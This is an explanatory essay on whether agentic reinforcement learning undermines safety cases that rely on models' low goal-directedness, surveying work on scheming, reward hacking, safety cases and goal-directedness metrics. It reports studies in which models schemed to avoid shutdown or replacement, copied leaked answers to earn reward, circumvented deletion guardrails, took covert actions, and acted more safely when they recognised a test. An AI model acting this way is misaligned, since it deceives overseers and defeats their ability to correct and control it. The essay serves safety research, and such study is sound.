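# How quickly agentic reinforcement learning undermines safety arguments based on low goal-directedness

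## Scheming, goal-directedness and reinforcement learning on long tasks

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability it would need to do harm. One such argument concerns scheming, or behaving as developers want while covertly pursuing a different goal. Scheming takes persistence, so a model that gives up easily or loses track of what it was doing seems unlikely to scheme, but further training can change how persistent it is.

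Suppose a developer tests a language model in March. The model stops early on most long tasks and drifts from its goal on others, so the testers judge it unable to scheme. The developer then trains it on long tasks for six more weeks. Does the judgment still hold in May, and if not, when did it stop holding?

Something close to the first part of this has happened. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, four research problems and 12 hours for each. It stopped working on three of them after 0.20, 1.12 and 1.28 hours. It spent 11.42 hours on the fourth, writing a program to steer a warehouse robot with as few button presses as possible. One version averaged 286 presses, but the model later removed the part that made this possible and submitted a version that needed 466. After training on 2,852 recordings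 of a stronger model at work, a copy of the same model used all 12 hours on every problem and submitted a robot program that needed 281.

These results come from one run per model per problem, and the training used imitation of recorded examples rather than reinforcement learning. No one tested for scheming. The training changed persistence with fewer than 3,000 examples.

A model's persistence can change without further training. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that use tools over many steps, on jobs such as collecting a set number of items. The agents took plausible individual steps but stopped before the count was complete. With a controller that tracked outstanding work, they finished 25–50% of the jobs in settings where standard controllers finished none. An assessment of a model on its own may therefore not apply to the same model running in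 better software.

### What counts as scheming

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains scheming through the example of a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible. Breaking the law often earns more than following it, so the trader breaks it and hides the evidence. To an outsider, this trader looks just as lawful as an honest one and better at the job.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, count a model as scheming only if its objectives differ from those its developers intended, it actively conceals those objectives, and it pursues them strategically, through plans of several steps. Earlier writers had used "scheming" for conduct during training, and Balesni and colleagues extend it to deployed models. The strategic condition depends on goal-directedness, since a plan of many steps fails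 if the model stops pursuing its goal partway through.

Most bad behaviour by AI models does not meet all three conditions. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a path has made an ordinary error; it had no rival goal and hid nothing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents that also lost important files, but by circumventing deletion guardrails to reach their objective, and treats that as scheming. The paper uses the weaker label "scheming-related" when a model pursues the wrong goal but hides nothing.

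Obeying a harmful instruction also differs from scheming. If a criminal asks for a fraudulent letter and the model writes it, the harmful goal is the criminal's, and Balesni and colleagues leave such misuse out of their account. A model that pretends to have completed a task, which OpenAI gives as typical of the most common failures, is harder to classify, because it conceals something but often has no plan beyond finishing the conversation.

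Of the related concepts, reward hacking causes the most confusion. It means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. In some, the scoring rule is at fault because it allows behaviour that misses the rule's purpose. In others, the rule is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. In a well-known case of reward hacking, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, and never finished the race.

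That agent did not know that anyone was scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes such cases from reward-seeking, in which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behaviour. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training or testing. Reward-seeking can be close to scheming, because a model might please its grader to protect some other goal. But the model could also value the score for its own sake, and the paper's measurement does not distinguish between these two motives.

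A model that schemes successfully looks well behaved, so researchers usually measure a proxy for scheming. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. In artificial tests before any training against this behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. These rates do not measure how steadily either model would pursue a hidden goal.

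### Trying and being able

Goal-directedness is an agent's tendency to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a goal. It differs from capability because how hard an agent tries need not depend on how skilled it is.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) showed the difference in a simulated world of blocks. The models could measure a block's height any number of times, but each measurement was noisy, so a good estimate took several. Models measured repeatedly when the estimate was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer measurements when it was only the first step towards building a tower. Most then built worse towers than they could have. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

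OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a similar gap at a later stage of the work. Both were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the entire job, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement first. Everitt and colleagues score goal-directedness from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use of the model's own capabilities. An agent that is bad at measuring would therefore still score 1 if it took every helpful measurement and built the best tower its poor estimates allowed, even if that tower was the wrong one.

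In practice it can be hard to tell whether a model lacks capability or goal-directedness. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. In mazes that were only partly visible to the model, even leading models kept retracing their steps, and the researchers could not easily tell whether the models lacked skill or were not pursuing the goal, so they used fully visible mazes instead.

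The distinction matters for a safety argument because a model that has the skills for long tasks but doesn't apply them may only need to change its behavior, which could happen sooner than a model could acquire skills it lacks. Everitt and colleagues slightly improved a model's performance just by telling it to "really go for it", though it still performed below the level its capabilities allowed.

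Such tests are also limited because they only measure pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt, whereas a scheming model would pursue one that nobody assigned. A model could show little goal-directedness when asked to build block towers but still pursue some other goal consistently.

### Learning from the final score

Language models first learn by predicting text (pre-training). Developers can then train them by imitation, as Zou and colleagues did, or by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result, so when that result scores well, whatever steps the model took become more likely.

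*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The model makes eight attempts at a task, such as repairing a fault in a program. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A grader scores each one, for example by running tests on the repaired program. Suppose two of the eight pass. The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of the others and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words and actions in the two successes become more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Each adjustment, or training step, uses 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 tasks. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model.

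The method trains the model on differences between attempts, so a task on which all eight fail provides no training signal. This is common with hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues screened tasks that required adding a whole new feature to an existing program, the model failed all of its first eight attempts on 82.66% of them. For most kinds of task, they therefore use 60% of the attempts on tasks that the model has solved at least once, favouring those it now solves about a quarter of the time.

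A grader that checks only the result does not measure how the model reached it. In one early run, the model recovered the answer from copies of the finished code left in the environment in 12.33% of all attempts at the new-feature tasks. These attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned any reward. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they identified, but until then training reinforced copying as well as programming.

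Early reinforcement learning on language models mostly used tasks in which the model receives a prompt, responds once and gets one score. In an agentic task, the model acts over many steps with tools. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the model's actions then alter its surroundings, it sees only part of those surroundings at a time, and the main reward may arrive only on completion. In the screening runs for Maco-RL, one attempt at a programming task could last 150 steps or 90 minutes.

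With attempts that long, a single reward at the end covers 150 decisions. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces its pointless detours along with the steps that mattered. If the model stops at step 20 with the work half done, it gets no reward, however good those 20 steps were, unless the grader gives partial credit, as the one for office tasks in Maco-RL does. Training therefore discourages giving up, which it could hardly do when the whole task was one answer.

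The meaning of "long" varies across this literature, though. Zou and colleagues trained on recordings that averaged 52.8 exchanges between model and computer. When they ran the same stronger model on tasks sampled from nine other collections built for training such agents, the averages ranged from 3.9 to 15.6 exchanges. Two developers who both report training on long tasks may therefore have given their models very different amounts of practice at persisting.

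Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The Maco-RL team trained a model on three kinds of task, then resumed from the saved checkpoint with a fourth kind added. A safety test examines one checkpoint, so if training resumes afterwards, people end up using a different model from the one tested, even if its name stays the same. Researchers can also compare checkpoints to study the effect of training directly. Højmark and colleagues ran the same tests on an early and a late checkpoint from a single o3 training run.

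Researchers often try to find out why a model behaved as it did by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI looked for hidden goals this way, and cautions that the method works only while training puts no pressure on what the reasoning contains. The method also misses cases. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to tempt two o3 checkpoints into pleasing the grader, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they took that action without stating the reason.

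### Per step, per unit of compute, per month

A claim that training "quickly" makes a model more goal-directed can refer to the rate of change per training step, per unit of computing power or per unit of calendar time, and these rates can differ widely.

The rate per training step is how much a trait changes with each update to the model. Behaviour can change a lot within a few dozen steps. In one variant of Maco-RL, which trained on one kind of task at a time in rotation, the reward on office tasks fell to zero at step 25, after roughly 6,400 attempts, and the model's tool use broke down. This was a loss of skill rather than a growth in persistence.

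Steps are a poor basis for comparing runs, because a step built from 90-minute attempts takes far more compute than one built from single answers. Researchers often compare runs by compute, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to performance against compute, and its prediction closely matched the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. The level at which the curve flattens depends on the training method. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, also took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on a different chip, which was 3.75% of the compute for its pre-training. At that ratio, a developer could increase reinforcement learning compute many times over before it matched pre-training. However, the curve describes the share of problems a model solves, and goal-directedness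 might not follow the same curve.

Calendar time depends on how many processors a developer has. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours takes about four days on a thousand processors and about six weeks on a hundred, if the work divides evenly. Zhang and colleagues say that agentic training usually takes weeks or months. Over longer periods, the calendar rate also reflects new models, better methods and larger budgets. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best public agents at the time could carry out tasks that take humans up to 30 minutes, with some longer exceptions. Experimental results are usually given in steps or compute, but a developer who relies on a test result needs to know the date to stop relying on it. Converting steps or compute into a date requires at least the number of processors, the length of an attempt and the date on which training resumes.

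## How low goal-directedness becomes an argument for safety

To rely on a model's lack of persistence, a developer has to build that weakness into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Balesni and colleagues sketched how such a case could deal with scheming. They break the risk into three probabilities and multiply them:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

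Suppose a developer puts the three factors at 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to a risk of 0.1%. If more training turns a model that probably can't scheme into one that certainly can, the first factor rises to 100% and the risk to 1%, even if the other two don't change. Balesni and colleagues expect real estimates to be badly calibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the arguments a developer could make.

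### What a developer can argue

In a safety case, an inability argument is an argument that a model lacks something it would need to cause the harm in question. Balesni and colleagues describe two, one of which is scheming inability. This is the argument that the model lacks either the reasoning needed for scheming or situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about its own training, testing and deployment. To scheme, a model with a goal of its own must realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, think of a response and carry it out, for example by cooperating until it has a better opportunity or evading the oversight.

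Harm inability, which concerns the last factor, is the argument that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it schemes and nobody tries to stop it. Testers check whether the model can hack, copy itself to other machines, sabotage AI research or persuade powerful people to take extreme actions.

In a harm control argument, the developer argues that safeguards would stop a scheming model that could otherwise do damage. A red team looks for ways the model could defeat the safeguards, a blue team defends and repairs them, and a judge decides whether each attack is fair and serious. The result is convincing only if the red team is better than the model at defeating safeguards, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that.

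Two supporting arguments concern the middle factor, whether a model that can scheme will do so. A developer can put the model in staged situations, such as an apparent chance to copy itself to an outside server, and show that it declines for a reason other than looking good. Researchers can also identify which features of training produce signs of scheming and show that this model's training had none of those features. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that neither argument was strong enough to be the main support of a safety case.

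A rise in goal-directedness would affect some of these arguments more than others. In a control test, the red team provides the persistence, so the result depends much less on whether the model tends to give up. The harm inability argument would be affected more. If a model abandons a ten-hour hacking test after one hour, the testers may record a lack of hacking skill when the model only lacked persistence, and a later, more persistent version could pass without learning anything new about hacking.

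### The argument as four premises

Balesni and colleagues rest scheming inability on awareness and reasoning, and do not use goal-directedness. Other researchers treat it as a further requirement. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, list it as a precondition of scheming alongside situational awareness and the capacity to see scheming as a sensible strategy. If scheming needs all of these, a model that lacks any one of them cannot scheme, and a developer could argue as follows:

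1. Scheming requires sustained pursuit of a goal.
2. This model scores below the level of goal-directedness that scheming needs.
3. The score reflects what the model can do, and not only what it did in the test.
4. Nothing since the test has changed this. (This is the premise that further training attacks.)

Therefore, the model cannot scheme.

If the developer resumes training and nobody repeats the test, the last premise may become false while the safety case stays the same.

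The premise about the score assumes that someone knows how much goal-directedness scheming requires, which is a problem even on the day of the test. No point on Everitt and colleagues' scale marks where scheming becomes possible. The level presumably depends on the scheme, since hiding one line in a program takes less persistence than misleading a research team for a year.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

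The best worked example of a scheming inability case relies on the model's limited abilities and not at all on its goal-directedness. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. They claimed that a misaligned model would need both stealth, meaning skill at getting around oversight, and situational awareness to do so, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

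They set the bar for stealth at the level of a top human. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need that level of stealth. They required only basic situational awareness. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed fewer than half of each.

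Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), a team of six, spent about four person-months checking this reasoning for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praise the case for being unusually explicit. They find moderate evidence that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use, which is the claim that matters. They reach the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind also did not prove that the model was trying its best in the tests.

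The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Each incident required only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks.

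Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would get past the same checks. Still, CrowdStrike is enough to weaken the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind had supported that premise with little more than an analogy. CrowdStrike is also a problem for an argument from low goal-directedness, because if one accepted change can do billions of dollars of damage, a model might not need to pursue a goal for very long.

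The reviewers also complain that the case doesn't define the system it covers. DeepMind tested the model, but employees use a model with instructions, memory, tools and monitoring software, which provide some of its information about its situation. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers' most fundamental concern is how long the case stays valid. DeepMind limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months, which Barrett and colleagues call an informal boundary with no measurable criteria. During those months the developer is working to build many of the abilities that the case assumes the model lacks, because situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds all make a model more useful. Developers have perhaps even more reason to train for persistence, since few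 customers want an agent that stops halfway through a job.

DeepMind's choice of abilities has the advantage that testers can check whether a model's stealth matches a skilled person's, whereas it is unclear what human standard a goal-directedness score should meet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, now has a tracked capability level for the two abilities.

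### What kind of goal-directedness scheming needs

The first of the four premises is plausible partly because it is vague about what "sustained pursuit of a goal" means. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which analyses whether training might produce schemers, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean agent, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, which could serve a different goal. A chess program with one component that scores positions and another that searches for moves is roughly like this. In a messy agent, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, rules of thumb and local drives, as it does in a person who wants to save money but keeps buying lunch.

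If scheming required "clean" goal-directedness, in which a model works as a general-purpose machine for achieving goals, the argument from low goal-directedness would be fairly strong. Models that skip measurements they can identify as necessary do not look like such machines.

But people are messy too, and some still keep up frauds for years. An embezzler can forget birthdays and miss dentist appointments without ever neglecting the false accounts. Messy goal-directedness is enough for scheming if it is reliable on the few matters the scheme depends on. An average score over many unrelated tasks could hide that reliability.

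Balesni and colleagues partly answer this worry. They expect the most dangerous schemers to have goals that persist across conversations, probably because training has built those goals into the model's weights. A model whose goals vary between conversations would be a threat only in particular deployments, where it would be easier to contain. Low goal-directedness might therefore be evidence against a campaign spanning thousands of conversations, but it is much weaker evidence against a single episode in which the model pursues the wrong goal for an hour.

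### From "does not" to "cannot"

Goal-directedness is a tendency, so a low score shows only how a model behaved under the conditions tested. To infer what the model can do, the tester has to show that other conditions would not have produced a much higher score.

Balesni and colleagues set a demanding standard for inability arguments. Testers should bring out performance close to the model's ceiling, using the best available software around the model, repeated rounds of finding and fixing its mistakes, and, wherever possible, training on examples of correct behaviour. For goal-directedness, testers would have to make a serious effort to get the model to persist and still fail.

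Zou and colleagues' models would not have met that standard, because a little training made them persist. Neither would Cai and colleagues' models, which persisted when given a better controller. Encouragement in the prompt had much less effect on Everitt and colleagues' models. Testers who try only a more motivating prompt could therefore easily conclude that a model is unable to persist, even if it would have persisted with a better controller.

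A prompt can also give a model something to pursue. Ruan and colleagues built 400 simulated workplaces in which a model with tools had a harmless task it could complete honestly. In some runs, its instructions added a long-term goal that conflicted with the task. For example, one model was told to audit a bank's security and to make sure the bank kept it deployed. The models schemed in about 22–32% of scenarios when they had no such goal, no pressure and no hints. Adding the goal raised this to 74–81% for the four models for which the paper gives figures, which include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the model if it failed, added only 2–8 percentage points.

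The size of that jump is more informative than the rates themselves. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during development, and they warn against reading the results as rates for real use. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. An AI judge decided what counted as scheming. In a check against human judgments, it caught every case that people considered scheming. People agreed with 83.03% of its scheming labels, and its overall accuracy was also 83.03%, which is possible only if it labelled every case that people considered non-scheming as scheming too. The judge probably overcounted scheming, which would inflate the low rates most.

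The experiment shows that a model with no apparent hidden goal of its own will often adopt a goal from its instructions and pursue it covertly. Finding no long-term goal in testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will lack one in every product built on it. The experiment measured scheming over fairly short tasks, so it doesn't show that a prompt can make a model persist for days.

*Evaluating and understanding scheming propensity in LLM agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. It places them in four realistic settings where they could protect themselves from shutdown, acquire resources or stop others from changing their goals, and varies their instructions and incentives. Agents rarely schemed by default. Adding passages written to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals raised scheming rates sharply, in one case to 59%.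 Passages taken from the instructions of real agent products rarely had this effect.

The behaviour induced in these experiments was also fragile. Removing a single tool cut its rate from 59% to single digits. An employee set on embezzling would look for another way if the company closed one account, but these agents mostly did not. This result fits well with Hopman and colleagues' view that current agents lack coherent long-term goals. The agents could scheme when given the right combination of instructions and tools, but little seemed to keep them scheming when circumstances changed.

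The fragility supports the claim that these agents were not very goal-directed. However, they still schemed in more than half of runs under the right prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the numbered argument's premise that scheming requires sustained pursuit of a goal. A defender could reasonably reply that a scheme that fails when one tool is removed is not the dangerous kind. But this reply weakens the conclusion from "the model cannot scheme" to "the model cannot scheme robustly", and the developer then has to show that fragile schemes could not do serious harm in the intended use.

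### Low propensity as evidence

A defender can also drop the claim that a model cannot scheme and argue only that it rarely does. If a model rarely schemes in realistic settings, under the kinds of instructions that companies use, then scheming in real use is probably rare too. Hopman and colleagues' finding about real product instructions supports this argument directly. A developer who controls those instructions does not have to account for every prompt that a researcher could invent.

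Tests of Google's models give some further support. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* used an automated auditor to run Gemini models through simulated tasks with opportunities for sabotage. The models misbehaved in around 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These misbehaviour rates are only weak evidence of how persistently the models would have pursued a goal.

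A rate of 2–3% may overstate the problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that behaviour that looks alarming often has a harmless explanation, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. The rate may also understate the problem, because the Gemini models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and typically acted more safely when they did.

Rare scheming is harder to rule out by testing. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities to scheme. If it behaved the same way in testing, 400 test runs would have about a 4% chance of catching it even once, but a million opportunities in real use would produce about 100 attempts. A low measured rate is therefore good evidence against frequent scheming but almost no evidence against scheming this rare.

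Making the argument this way also has a drawback, because it now concerns whether the model will scheme, the factor for which Balesni and colleagues accept only supporting arguments. They state explicitly that those arguments assume nobody will modify the model, for instance by further training, in a way that makes it more likely to scheme. This assumption is nearly the same as the last premise of the numbered argument. A developer who plans more reinforcement learning on long tasks cannot simply assume it, whether the safety case describes low goal-directedness as an inability or as a tendency.

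### How much weight the argument carries in practice

Arguments about what models cannot do already support decisions about leading models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm. In Balesni and colleagues' terms, it combines inability, alignment and control arguments.

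METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not sure that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

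Limited capability is a broader idea than low goal-directedness, so the review does not endorse the numbered argument. But it does show that when the other arguments are thin, a judgment of low risk can depend heavily on a model's weaknesses. If those weaknesses went away, the reviewers would lose their main reason for agreeing that the risk was low. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own analysis is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

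The margin may already be narrow for a related risk, that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR examined this risk in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much more access than before, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

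## How goal-directedness is measured and what distorts the score

An argument that a model is not goal-directed enough to scheme depends on a way to measure goal-directedness. Counting completed tasks is not sufficient, because a model may fail a task only because it lacks the skill.

### The GD score

Everitt and colleagues handle this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved. They define their score, GD, as follows:

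GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capability − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing actions at random, and subtracting it stops the agent from getting credit for luck. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated what the agent could do.

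The return with full use of capability is the difficult quantity to measure, because nobody can directly observe a model trying its hardest. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one separately. They then simulate an agent that performs every part of the full task as well as the model performed that part alone.

In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model only has to report the height of one block, and the testers record its error. A simulation then takes the true block heights from a real run, adds to each an error drawn from those recorded in the subtask, and stacks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights. The average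 true height of the tower over 10,000 simulations estimates how tall a tower the model would have built if it had measured as carefully during the task as it did in the subtask.

The other three tasks use more skills. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights from the start and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It must think of possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, move by move. Each move has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia. In the Combined task, the model also isn't given the blocks' heights, so it has to measure, plan and build.

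In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three Google Gemini models, three OpenAI GPT models and two Anthropic Claude models. Each model did 30 runs, with different random seeds, of every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very high on Plan and Execute, even though they didn't solve it perfectly, because they built towers as well during the full task as when building was the only job.

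A long conversation can make a model worse at everything, which would look like low goal-directedness. As a check, the Gemini models were led through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. They generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length explains only part of the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. The consistent ranking is reasonable evidence for this within block-building, but it agrees less well with a more direct test of persistence. In that test, a tower of 15 blocks collapses while the model is building it, and the model can start again or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the GD ranking for all of the eight models except the three Gemini models. Rebuilding after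 a setback is arguably closer to what a long scheme would require than measuring a block carefully.

The evidence that encouragement in the prompt is only a partial help comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Information Gathering. The same model built shorter towers when told that its answer didn't matter.

All eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer ones. The experiment therefore cannot show how goal-directed current models are, and is useful mainly for understanding the measure itself.

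### Better results with a lower score

Because the bottom of the fraction depends on the model's skills, the score can fall while the model improves. Consider an invented agent that does the two-block task with a random return of 15 cm. Its towers average 16.6 cm, and full use of its measuring skill would give 17.0 cm:

GD = (16.6 − 15) / (17.0 − 15) = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80

Training then makes the agent much better at measuring a single block, but only a little more careful when measuring is one step in a larger job. Its towers now average 16.8 cm, and full use of its skill would give 17.5 cm:

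GD = (16.8 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72

A benchmark based on tower height would show an improvement, although the agent now uses a smaller share of its ability. If its measuring skill had not changed, the same 16.8 cm would have raised the goal-directedness score to 0.90. Benchmark gains therefore cannot be used to measure gains in goal-directedness, which can rise or fall with the same benchmark gain.

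The drop from 0.80 to 0.72 shouldn't reassure a developer, either, because the trained agent achieves more of its goal. Its unused skill has also grown, from 0.4 cm to 0.7 cm, and a better prompt or controller might bring that out.

The score depends on small differences in tower height. With three blocks of random height, even a perfect builder would average only 16.25 cm, so the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers at most 1.25 cm. A change of one millimetre in average height therefore moves the score by at least 0.08, as much as the drop in the example. Thirty runs may not be enough to detect a change that small between two checkpoints.

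### Other ways to measure it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. It measures an agent's goal-directedness by how much better an observer can predict the agent's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

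The paper's example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it pursues cheese imperfectly can give the correct direction a probability of 0.8 and the other direction 0.2. The average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is then −0.50. An observer who treats the choice as a coin toss gets −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its choices perfectly.

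Each extra decision raises the maximum score, so scores from long and short tasks are not directly comparable. The measure also doesn't separate trying from skill, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low however much it wanted cheese. Tom Everitt worked on both this measure and the later GD score, and the GD score paper criticises earlier measures for this weakness.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, the agent's score for the official goal also fell, even though it kept playing optimally, because more routes now succeeded. In general, when almost any behaviour succeeds at a task, success is weak evidence of how hard the agent was trying.

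*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) looks for behaviour that resembles the result of optimising a sparse reward, which is given in only a few situations and so favours planning ahead. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell optimised behaviour from random behaviour in small artificial environments. The most useful clue was whether the agent stayed where it was. Agents that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and tended to reach more of the available states.

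The researchers then trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions learned from one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even after the researchers switched to a different set of maths problems. It placed versions that had learned from ten tokens between the two kinds.

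This shows that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, but the sparsely trained models may not have pursued anything more persistently. Outcome-based reinforcement learning often gives one reward at the end of a long attempt, so a classifier that equates sparse reward with goal-directedness might label a model goal-directed because it was trained this way, regardless of how it behaves.

Arghal and colleagues combine a test of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side, and compared each move with the shortest route. The model made more wrong moves as the mazes became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. Some mazes contained a key but no door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of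 its wrong moves in these mazes took it towards the key.

The researchers also trained a probe, a small network that reconstructs the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right in the reconstructed one. In those cases the model may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were, but a test of behaviour alone would count the moves as poor pursuit of the goal.

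Some of those matches must be due to chance, because in an open maze two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. In the most cluttered mazes, where fewer directions work, the figure fell to 37.4%. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the map that the probe recovered.

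Studies with similar names may measure different traits. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that AI agents operating a computer showed "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of cases on average, meaning they put the request ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability. This is closer to poor judgement than to persistence. Models trained specifically to use computers showed less of it than general-purpose models, but these were different models, not checkpoints from one training run. Other research measures how random a model's errors are, which is also a separate trait.

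A model can also be too persistent. In the goal-commitment task of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), participants could abandon a goal when a better one became available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 was also more reluctant to switch than people were, which slightly reduced the number of goals it completed (36.67 on average, against 38.63 for people). That reluctance would still score highly on a test that measured only persistence.

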